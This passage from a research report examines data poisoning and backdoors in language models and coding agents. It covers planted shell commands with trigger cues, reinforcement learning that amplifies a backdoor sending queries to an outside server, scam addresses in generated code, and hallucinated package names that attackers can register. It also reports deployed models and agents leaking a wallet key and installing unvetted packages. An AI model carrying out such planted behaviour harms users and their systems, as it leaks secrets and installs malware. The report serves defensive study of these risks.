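| A, 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% | 50.9% |
| A, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% | 10.9% |
| A, 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% | 0.7% |
| B, 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8% and 20.0% | 1.8% |
| B, 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3% and 9.4% | 0.4% |
| B, 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0% and 3.6% | 0.1% |

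Agents trained without planted text never produced the command. They otherwise performed almost the same as the poisoned agents, so a developer who checked only ordinary test scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. On five general benchmarks, the clean 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.3% and the poisoned ones 58.5%. On a test of command-line tasks, the final clean agent gave exactly the expected command 11.9% of the time and the poisoned agents 11.5%.

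Models usually produced the command much more often after fine-tuning on clean data. In condition A, the 4-billion-parameter model produced it on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining (runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%) and on 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, which also let it act on what it had absorbed earlier. A low score right after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. The two later stages made little difference in condition A. In condition B, the rate went from 13.1% after fine-tuning to 13.8% and then 10.5%.

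### What any of 32 attempts means

Counting a prompt as a success if any attempt succeeds makes rare behaviour look common. Suppose each of 32 attempts at a prompt has an independent 1% chance of producing the command. At least one attempt will then produce it on about 27.5% of prompts (1 − 0.99^32).

Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the same cue across many turns and users, and an attacker needs only one success. The measure makes sense for a developer assessing total risk. For a user making one request, the single-attempt figure is the relevant one, and in condition B it was below 2% even for the largest model.

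Comparing the two measures also shows that the successes in condition B were concentrated on relatively few prompts. If every prompt had had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one success, but only 10.5% did. Averaging three unequal runs explains only a small part of this gap. On the prompts that had any success, the command appeared in about 17% of attempts. Even in condition A, where half of all attempts succeeded, 7.3% of prompts never led to the command. A tester with a limited budget would therefore do better to try many different prompts than to repeat a few many times.

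### Why 2,500 documents did less than 250

Hu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with fewer planted documents and tested it in condition B. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the final agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of single attempts (about 22 of 32,000). It never did so on the same tasks without the cue. With 50,000 documents, the figures were 0.8% and 0.04%. Twenty times as much planted text is unlikely to weaken the effect, so the difference is most likely noise. Each figure comes from one training run.

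In five further runs across all three model sizes, 250 documents had no measurable effect, although the same number was enough to make models produce gibberish, which Anthropic describes as a simple, low-stakes behaviour.

Document counts are a poor basis for this comparison because the documents in the agent study averaged only about 200 tokens. The 2,500 documents came to about 500,000 tokens, little more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents, yet the results were very different.

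Hu's agent had read ten million planted tokens in the run with 50,000 documents, yet it produced the planted command on only 0.8% of prompts. Post-training may be part of the reason, since Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining, but Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish survived post-training with a million planted tokens. The required output probably matters more, because a command, unlike gibberish, has to be right in every part that the test checks. The agent also had to produce the command when the user had asked for something else, just after clean fine-tuning had given it many thousands of examples of answering such requests properly.

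The content of the planted documents also mattered a great deal. At the same 0.1% share, another set of documents led the 4-billion-parameter agent to produce the command on only 3.2% of prompts in condition A and on almost none in condition B. The Decoder's article on the gibberish result, *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, noted that earlier studies had suggested more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, would be much harder to plant. The agent results at low counts suggest the same.

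### Ten planted examples and a name

A behaviour can also be easy to plant when the output is simple. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten planted ones. The planted examples answered creative writing requests and mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person. As with a false endpoint, the only trigger was the kind of request.

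Averaged over 16 versions of the experiment, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of the poems the models wrote after training. For 11 of the 12 models, the rate passed 70% in the version that affected that model most. This worst-case figure has attracted more attention than the average. On unrelated tasks, the planted content appeared less than 0.5% of the time on average. Training went through the data six times, so ten planted examples amounted to 60 exposures.

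Model size hardly mattered here, in contrast to the agent study. The average success rate was 38.4% for the smallest model, 52.2% for the one with 14 billion parameters and 47.6% for the largest. Answer length mattered more. In one comparison, the success rate was 33.7% for answers of about 100 words and 11.4% for answers of about 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues think a single name makes up too little of a long answer to have a strong effect in training. A false address in a long program might have a similarly weak effect, though they tested only English creative writing and leave code to future work.

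In some versions, the planted examples named several members of a class, such as years or people. When the examples named years, the models picked up a general habit of mentioning a year. They used 39 different years on average, about 82% of which had not appeared in the planted examples. When the examples named people, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen, and did this much less often than they mentioned years. Endpoints and package names are probably more like people's names in this respect.

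The fine-tuning method made the largest difference. Success averaged 43.1% when the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and 4.7% when they trained all of the model's weights. They suggest that an adapter concentrates the planted signal in a small set of weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters, and Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate alone can raise the number of planted examples needed severalfold. Full fine-tuning may therefore be less protective than it appears from the 4.7% average.

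### When reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behaviour

In the agent study, reinforcement learning had little effect on the planted command, which none of the 200 training tasks rewarded. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, examined a case where the planted behaviour was rewarded. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to send the user's question to an outside server.

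Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. Afterwards the rate was 40% to 98% on the kinds of prompts used in training and 13% to 30% on new kinds, although the training data and scoring were clean. The server's answers were correct more often than the models' own, so training favoured responses that used it. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the behaviour did not appear for the first 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. The model's accuracy on new questions also rose, from about 10% to about 30%, which a developer would normally take as a good sign.

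When Lai and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on a lower share of planted examples, the same 600 steps did not elicit the behaviour. They also tested whether text returned by the server could change a model's later answers. Qwen3-8B acquired a lasting preference for a brand, and in a separate run its rate of insecure code on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for a model without the planted behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to copy the promotional text and did not acquire the brand preference, but it still sent questions to the server.

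Taken with the agent study, this suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the planted behaviour helps with the training tasks. The reward is the same for a true endpoint and a false one if both return what the task needs. A false endpoint that leads nowhere would get no reward, and training might discourage it. Nobody has tested this with a fact planted during pretraining, but it is a reason to check a model again after reinforcement learning, even if it passed before.

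### Larger models and longer training

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack succeeded more often in larger models when the corpus stayed the same. In their runs with 50,000 planted documents, the corpus grew with the model, from 15 billion tokens to 40 billion and 100 billion. In condition B, the final agents produced the command on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. The rate did not rise steadily with size, though with one run at each size these figures may be mostly noise. Extending the trend from 4 billion parameters to models many times larger would be a guess.

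The clean training in this study was also short. For the 4-billion-parameter model, all the stages after pretraining together took about 6% as much processor time as pretraining. Commercial developers do far more reinforcement learning than the 200 short tasks used here. Longer training might gradually erase a planted command, as further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language switch in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It might also strengthen the command if using it happened to increase the model's reward.

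Every planted command in the study was a fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the machine or vulnerabilities fitted to the program an agent is editing, and it is unclear whether pretraining could plant those as durably. This limit matters less for endpoints and package names, which are also fixed strings. A more important limit is that the agents responded to a cue, which a false endpoint normally lacks.

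The test also counted the commands that an agent wrote, but did not run them. A language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of them in condition A and 93.7% in condition B could work, so most would have taken effect unless a sandbox had blocked them or a person had refused them. No published experiment has planted a command in the pretraining data of a frontier-scale agent and followed it through to the finished product. The nearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5, but the planting there happened during fine-tuning.

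## Malicious endpoints found in the output of deployed models

Unlike in experiments with planted text, outsiders rarely know what is in a deployed model's training data, but anyone can ask the model for code and check the addresses in it. In the best-known case, a theft in November 2024, a user lost about $2,500 through a script from ChatGPT.

### A trading script from ChatGPT

The victim, who posts on X as r_ocky.eth, wanted a program that would buy a token on pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The victim published the conversation with ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues describe it. ChatGPT first wrote a script for a different blockchain, then a general one for Solana that used a legitimate library. When the victim specified pump.fun, which has no official programming interface, ChatGPT wrote a script that sent the private key of the victim's wallet to a fraudulent address.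 Anyone who has that key controls everything in the wallet. Legitimate services never ask for it, because users can sign transactions on their own machines and send only the signature.

The script didn't work at first, and the victim debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes, the attacker had emptied the wallet. The victim had used a main wallet instead of a test account and blamed haste, according to heise online's news report *ChatGPT*. There were probably other victims. Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, reports that a wallet thought to be the attacker's had taken in more than $100,000.

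The security company Netcraft reports in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* that the attacker promoted the fraudulent service in blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. Chen and colleagues also mention Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, and found the service still running in August 2025 under a slightly different domain. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools, which Netcraft takes as evidence that the campaign was reaching programmers through their assistants. However, a programmer who uses such a tool can still copy an address from a tutorial.

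### Training data or a web search

Yu Xian, who founded the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the theft a case of AI poisoning, and Chen and colleagues present it as an example of a model absorbing malicious training data. But ChatGPT seems to have found the address in a web search, which is a simpler explanation, because the victim's screenshot shows a "sources" section, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*.

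CryptoSlate reports that the domain was two months old at the time of the theft. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023. If ChatGPT was running that model, its training data almost certainly did not contain the address.

The theft therefore probably happened because the model took the address from a page in its input. The dozens of repositories may have made the address easier for a search tool to find, but they are not evidence of how many copies a model needs in training to learn it.

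### From scam sites to programming requests

Scam2Prompt, the audit that Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, excludes addresses that come from a search. It started with two public lists of scam addresses, which had 187,555 and 119,828 entries. Many of the sites had disappeared, and the researchers could read 28,570 pages. Three language models used the visible text of these pages to write 265,114 short programming requests, such as one for code to check in for a flight through a named travel site.

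GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which Chen and colleagues date to 2024, then wrote code for the requests. An automated tool extracted every address from the code and submitted each one to three detection services. A generated program counted as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs were malicious across 12 combinations, which paired each of three models that wrote requests with each of four that wrote code. The rates ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%. In total, nearly 44,000 of the 1.06 million programs were malicious. More random sampling made little difference. When the researchers repeated four of the combinations with it, the rates were 4.19% to 5.09%.

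Some of the malicious addresses were on neither of the original lists. Chen and colleagues reported them to the wallet company MetaMask, which runs one of the lists, and its maintainers confirmed 62 and added them. Because the training data of the four models ended by August 2024, the researchers infer that these sites had probably been active for over a year undetected. That inference holds only if the models learned the addresses in training.

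### Results for seven models from 2025

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from the 3,150 requests for which all four models had written malicious code. They kept all 1,159 requests that did not name a known scam address and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did. Three of the researchers then read these 1,559 requests and removed 182 that asked for information or manual steps instead of code. About half of the remaining 1,377 concern cryptocurrency and related services, and the rest cover subjects such as shopping, finance and travel.

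The table gives the share of requests for which each model wrote malicious code. The last column covers only the 637 requests that every model answered with code.

| Model | All 1,377 requests | The 1,035 that name no scam address | Requests blocked by a content filter | The 637 that all models answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 553 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 24 | 25.6% |
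| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 115 | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 18 | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 1 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 3 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 12 | 49.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate largely because its filter blocked 40% of the requests. On the 637 requests that every model answered, its lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant. The filter probably also kept users from getting some safe answers.

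These figures come from the conference paper. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, describes an earlier version with 1,559 requests and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. Published results on the benchmark stop at models from 2025, so whether models released in 2026 do better is unknown.

### What a guardrail and a web search caught

Chen and colleagues also tested NeMo Guardrails, a safety tool from Nvidia, with a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. They added the use of scam addresses to its list of unsafe categories. It blocked none of the requests and flagged only eight of the 3,441 malicious programs the seven models had written. This is not very surprising, because the code was usually ordinary apart from the address, and an address's spelling doesn't reveal who runs the server.

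Letting GPT-4o search the web helped more. The researchers also told it to return a warning instead of code if an address was unsafe. Its rate of malicious code fell from 50.0% to 29.4%, and it gave the warning for 208 of the 1,377 requests. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing or returned pages that did not clearly identify the site as a scam. Sometimes the model found relevant evidence but used the address anyway. The researchers recommend checking every address against lists of known scams before the user receives the code. As far as they knew, none of the deployed models did this.

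### What the rates measure

Nobody has measured how often a programmer receives a malicious address in everyday work. Every request behind the 4.24% and the benchmark results came from the text of a scam site, and the models that wrote the requests had instructions to include several terms specific to that site. Few programmers ask about such services, so the everyday rate is probably much lower. The benchmark is even more selective, because it comes from the 1.2% of requests on which all four earlier models had failed.

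GPT-4o's results show how much this selection matters. The benchmark contains only requests for which GPT-4o had written malicious code, so its initial rate was 100%. When the researchers gave it the same requests again in November 2025, about two months later, the rate was 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. But hosted models can answer the same request differently even with randomness turned off, and requests selected because a model failed once will include some on which it usually succeeds. Changes in the detection services' lists could also have contributed.

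Whatever the cause, the right baseline for the newer models is this 50%, not 100%. Four of the seven did almost as badly as GPT-4o did on its second attempt, while the other three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, did clearly better.

The rates also depend on the detection services. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* notes that the labels come from automated detectors and that Chen and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the people who reviewed the requests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can flag a legitimate site that criminals hijacked and the owner has since recovered. The detectors are also not fully independent of the data the audit started from. In one example in their paper, a detector based its warning on MetaMask's list, which had supplied many of the original scam addresses. Detectors may also flag any address on a listed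 domain, even if the model invented the rest of the address and no server exists there. Code that contains such an address is wrong but may be harmless.

### Recalled or guessed addresses

The audit is relevant to planted facts only if the models learned the addresses from training data. But 63% of the 3,150 requests on which all four models failed contained a known scam address, which the models could have copied from the request. The 4.24% therefore includes an unknown number of programs that repeated an address the user had supplied.

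Chen and colleagues reply in their conference slides that the request does not have to contain a scam address. Models also failed on the 1,035 benchmark requests that contained no such address, and sometimes gave malicious addresses that were missing from the original lists. Six of the seven newer models did slightly worse on these requests than on the full benchmark.

This rules out simple copying as the full explanation, but the models could still have guessed some addresses. Many of these requests name a service, and its address can often be guessed from that name. A model whose training data never mentioned Example Weather could still generate `api.example-weather.example`, because many real services use that pattern. If criminals had registered that domain, the code containing it would count as malicious.

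In one example from the paper, the models very likely guessed the address. The request asked for a program to work with a Bitcoin-mixing service whose name was written like a web domain. All four earlier models and six of the seven newer ones gave an address that a detector flagged, and the seventh, GPT-5, refused. The models built their addresses from the name in the request, some by adding `api` in front and others by adding a path at the end. Comments in the code from Grok Code Fast 1 describe the address as assumed and tell the user to check it against the service's documentation.

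The overlap between models is ambiguous in the same way. Across the full audit, each of the four earlier models gave between 3,395 and 3,737 different malicious domains, and all four gave 2,029 of the same ones. The full addresses overlapped much less, with 6,725 to 8,510 from each model but only 1,119 common to all four. Chen and colleagues conclude that companies collecting data separately had absorbed the same scam sites from the public web. However, guessing would produce the same pattern, since four models given the same service name would tend to produce the same domain but different details after it.

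The best evidence for recall may come from a test of model size. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark on three versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. All three wrote malicious code about 46% of the time when the request named a scam address, but the rates were 31.3%, 40.2% and 39.7% when it did not. The researchers suggest that the smallest model's rate was lower because it more often fails to complete difficult tasks, but that should have lowered its rate on both kinds of request. A better explanation is that the two larger models knew more about the services, although they may also have been better at guessing.

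Other tests confirm that models guess addresses. Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the accounts of 50 well-known brands. The models named 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or empty. Some of the 28 may once have been real sites that appeared in the models' training data. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses web archives to distinguish pages that have disappeared from addresses that models invented. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address, but archives are incomplete, so the distinction is only approximate.

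A domain that a model guesses can also become malicious later. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes models that invent domains for outside resources in the code they write, and the risk that a criminal could register one. The same can happen with invented package names. An auditor who later checked the code would find a known scam address, even though the site did not exist when the model was trained. This possibility weakens the inference that the 62 newly found sites had been online for more than a year.

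Registration dates could help separate recall from guessing. A model can't have memorized a site that appeared after its training data ended, so the rate of malicious addresses in its answers to requests about such sites would show how often guessing alone produces them. A higher rate for older sites of the same kind would be evidence of recall. Addresses unrelated to the service's name would be even stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to guess them.

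### How many copies were in the training data

Even when a model has clearly recalled a malicious address, we can't determine from the audit how many training pages contained it. Inferring that number from the output would require details of the corpus and training schedule, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

Researchers who study citations use a paper's citation count as a partial substitute for how often its title, authors and year appear in a closed model's training data, which they can't count. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 gave more accurate details for papers with more citations, and reproduced the details almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also uses citation counts, to test whether larger models recall less-cited papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large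 Language Models* (2025) treats recall and invention as two outcomes of one process, in which a model tends to reproduce common records and make up rare ones. By that reasoning, if an address appeared only a few times in a model's training data, the model may produce a version that is partly memorized and partly made up.

The number of citations can differ from the number of training copies, since one citation may appear on many web pages or on none that a crawler can read. For a scam address, the natural substitute would be the number of public pages that mention it, but this number falls as sites take the pages down. After the 2024 theft, GitHub quickly removed the repository that the victim had reported, according to heise online. A count made now will miss some pages that a crawler may have collected earlier.

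Counts from the web can also greatly overstate how many pages reach a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that feeds web crawlers machine-made nonsense. Two monthly crawls by Common Crawl had captured 36 of them. FineWeb, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, contained one among more than 443 million documents from the same two crawls. The researchers had predicted about one, because their own reconstruction of the filters let through 3% of such pages. Realistic tutorials probably pass the filters much more often than nonsense.

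When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can directly count the copies of a malicious endpoint in it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes the output of OLMo, an open language model, and finds word-for-word matches in its full training data of several trillion tokens within a few seconds. The method works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so commercial developers could run the same search for their own models.

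Partial matches in a corpus search can look like a match for a whole web address. Suppose a model outputs `api.weather.example`, and the corpus contains `api.weather` on one page and `weather.example` on another, but never the whole address. OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so it could highlight the whole address as if it occurred in the corpus. The tracing tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) merges two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus, so it would show that the model had assembled the address from parts.

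An audit could give the Scam2Prompt requests to an open model and search its training data for every malicious address it produces. Addresses that never appear there would almost certainly be guesses. For the others, researchers could compare how often each address appears in the data with how often the model produced it. They could also include scam addresses from the data that the model never produced, to show how many were as common as the repeated ones. Nobody appears to have published such an audit, and its counts would apply only to the open model.

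## Invented package names that become repository facts

Models guess both package names and web addresses, but the package names are much easier to check. Nearly all public Python packages are on the PyPI registry, and JavaScript packages are on npm. A researcher can look up whether a name exists there and often when it was first registered. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, point out that such a list is finite, so, unlike with most facts that models get wrong, it is always possible to determine whether a package exists.

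Unlike a planted dependency, a hallucinated package name needs no example in the training data or the input, because the model can put a plausible name together from parts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model turns `google.protobuf`, the path Python programs use to import a library, into the name of a package that isn't on the list. Removing planted names from the training data therefore doesn't stop a model from inventing others.

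An invented package name becomes dangerous when someone registers it and uploads malicious software under it. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, credits Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security with documenting this attack in 2023. The term "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson in April 2025.

### How often models invent names

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) report the largest measurement of invented package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the requests were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names they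 collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from registry lists of January 2024. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones, so the overall figure mostly describes open models of that time.

The researchers then repeated 500 requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. A model can therefore repeat a string consistently without having memorized it, so consistent output alone is not evidence of a planted fact.

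*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% for five newer models in May 2026. A corrected version in November lowered the range to 3.63% to 5.02%. Each model had answered the 2024 requests once in April, giving 199,840 answers in total, and a program had extracted the names from install commands and import statements. The first version compared these names with old registry lists. It also counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package and its module can have different names, as with the Pillow package, which is imported with `import PIL`. For the November version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and compared each package's creation date with the date of the answer.

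| Model | Invented, of all package names | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name | Requests without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
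| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per name but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of requests. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with open weights, is no longer an outlier.

The best commercial model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best models hardly improved in two years by this measure. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues also found that models invented more names when a request concerned packages or questions from the previous year. None of these topics was recent by 2026, so the newer models may do worse on packages released this year. On the other hand, they were tested without tools, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right one.

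All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but about 42% of all occurrences of invented names. More than half are one character away from a real package name. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), by contrast, tested newer models on requests from real chat logs and found that most invented names appeared only once. Both results are possible if models share a small set of common mistakes and otherwise make different ones.

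Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with as few as 1.3 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they gave were invented. Counting modules that come with Python itself as missing packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

### Flagged names that already exist

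Raj and Sahu reported in *Names Can Hurt* (August 2026) that half of the names they had flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI. They gave 300 Python requests to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and passed its failures to one with 70 billion. A program looked up every name on PyPI. If the name existed, a classifier judged from the name and a few package details whether it was suspicious. The program flagged 179 of the 823 names, 89 of them missing from PyPI and 90 already on it.

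Raj and Sahu describe the 90 as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but acknowledge that they did not check them all. Their list suggests that many were neither. Six names (`pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`) account for 54 of the 90 flags, and each matches, ignoring capitalization, the name used to import a well-known library. The program took names from import statements as well as install commands, so it could flag `import skimage`, which is the correct way to import the scikit-image package. Churilov removed this kind of error in November.

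Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of the names on 2 September and found that all four existed. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files, although the PDF tool is called `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package formats plain-text tables and was last released in November 2012, so nobody can have registered it to exploit language models. A user who installs it to read PDFs gets the wrong software but hasn't been attacked.

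Registrations after a model has invented a name are rarer. In Churilov's study, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Researchers also reserve such names to protect users, so a registration doesn't prove bad intent. Old malware may be a bigger concern, since the models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had removed.

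Churilov also had an unplanned test of whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. A list of the names that all five models had invented was accidentally public from April to November. In that time, 1 of the 104 names on the corrected list was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, so the rates were about equal. But with so few registrations, the study could only have reliably detected a large increase, from 1% to about 10%.

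### From one commit to 237 repositories

React-codeshift, a blend of two real package names, shows how an invented name can become a planted one. The commit that introduced it went to the public repository wshobson/agents on 17 October 2025. At least two of its 47 skills (instruction files) told the agent to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads a package from npm if it is missing and then runs it. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the files. Nobody has published a record of a model producing the name, so the claim that a model invented it is a plausible inference.

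People then copied the files. About 100 of the 237 repositories were forks that kept the file in its original place, and one user copied it into more than 30 projects. Somebody translated it into Japanese, and another user replaced npx with a similar tool but kept the package name. Eriksen traced all 237 repositories back to the October commit, so none was independent evidence that the package existed.

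The command could only fail until 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name with an empty package. The package was downloaded about 74 times that day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 times on the next five days. New packages that nobody uses normally get 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and security scanners on the first day and none afterwards, so Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents that followed the skill files. This inference is reasonable, but npm's download counts don't show who or what made each request, and programmers who copied the command could also have caused the downloads. There is also no evidence of attempts before the registration, although they seem likely.

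The source file no longer contains the invented name. Tessl's catalogue page for the skill, *react-modernization*, shows it using the real jscodeshift, and Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an audit dated 7 March, describes the same command. Forks don't get the correction unless their owners update them. There may also be more copies than Eriksen found. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated audit from February, lists 20,990 stars and 2,347 forks for the skill. The audit marks these figures as suspect, but they may be those of the source repository.

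The error became a planted fact on 17 October 2025, when the commit put it in public material that other models could read, which could happen without anyone intending it. After the name was registered in January, a command that used to produce an error installed whatever the name's owner had uploaded. The registration also made the name harder to recognise as an invention, because a registry lookup now finds a package. Eriksen's package is harmless, but someone else could have registered the name first.

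### What one file can do

An agent that reads react-codeshift in a skill file only has to copy the name, so one reading can be enough. This case therefore has no equivalent of the 16 copies in *Hubble* or the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

The number of copies affects how likely an agent is to come across one, but how often agents read the files matters more. A single file on a software company's website may reach more agents than hundreds of forks that nobody opens.

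*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan by researchers at an Israeli startup of 6,214 live websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers looked for llms.txt files, which describe a website's contents for AI systems, and a longer variant of them. They found 8,265 files, and 120 of these, each on a different site, named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists both hallucination and outdated documentation among the possible reasons, so only some of these names were inventions.

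The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded test packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installations. These included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. These records are much better evidence than download counts because they show that agents started some of the installations.

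But it does not give an adoption rate. Nobody knows how many agents read the 120 files without installing anything, or how many of the installations a person approved. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents treat companies' documentation as ground truth and that the people supervising them don't question it either. The installations are consistent with his description, but we can't tell from them how often it holds.

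Raj and Sahu did count adoptions, in a very small test without project files. Ten of their requests asked for an invented package by name. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model used the requested name once, a similar name three times and real packages in the other six cases. So even a small model doesn't always use the package name it is given. But these requests left the model to choose a package and write the code, while a skill file supplies a finished command that the agent has been told to run. A more useful experiment would give current agents ordinary tasks in projects whose files name a harmless test package, and record how often they install it, look it up first or replace it.

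People also adopt invented names. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) recounts how a security researcher registered an empty package under a Python name that models often invent. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the name appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's open-source project. Mirrors and scanners probably account for some of the downloads. The instructions are stronger evidence of adoption, because the company's documentation directed readers to a package that began as a model's mistake.

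### Generated code as training data

If developers train new models on repositories that contain invented names, those models might learn the names and write them into more code. Machine-written files containing react-codeshift were in public repositories for months, and crawlers collect similar files in bulk. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files from one crawl. A plugin had generated about two thirds of them. No published study shows that a model has learned an invented package name from such files.

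React-codeshift itself is a weak candidate for absorption. Most of the copies are nearly identical, so deduplication would probably leave only a few, such as the Japanese translation and some reorganised versions. In *Hubble*, models memorised little of strings with so few copies. A crawl after the correction would also collect the right command from the source repository, although training on the repository's history could reintroduce the old one.

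The 104 names that all five models invented do not establish the loop, because they could have arisen without it. Churilov suggests shared training data as one possible cause, since tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name. But people could have written those pages long before models wrote much code. The other suggested cause is that models apply the same naming conventions too broadly, which requires no shared source. The study's results aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

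The overall rates don't settle the matter either. They haven't risen since 2024, which might suggest that generated code isn't filling training data with invented names. But a few learned names would hardly change an average over thousands, and developers may have improved their data or training enough to hide a small effect.

Dates offer a better test for a single name, as they would for scam addresses. If a model's training data ended before 17 October 2025 and it uses react-codeshift without outside text, it almost certainly invented the name. Researchers could give the same requests to later models from the same developer and see whether the name becomes more common. An increase would suggest that the later models had learned the name, but researchers would have to compare it with the change for invented names that never spread, because newer models differ in more than their data.

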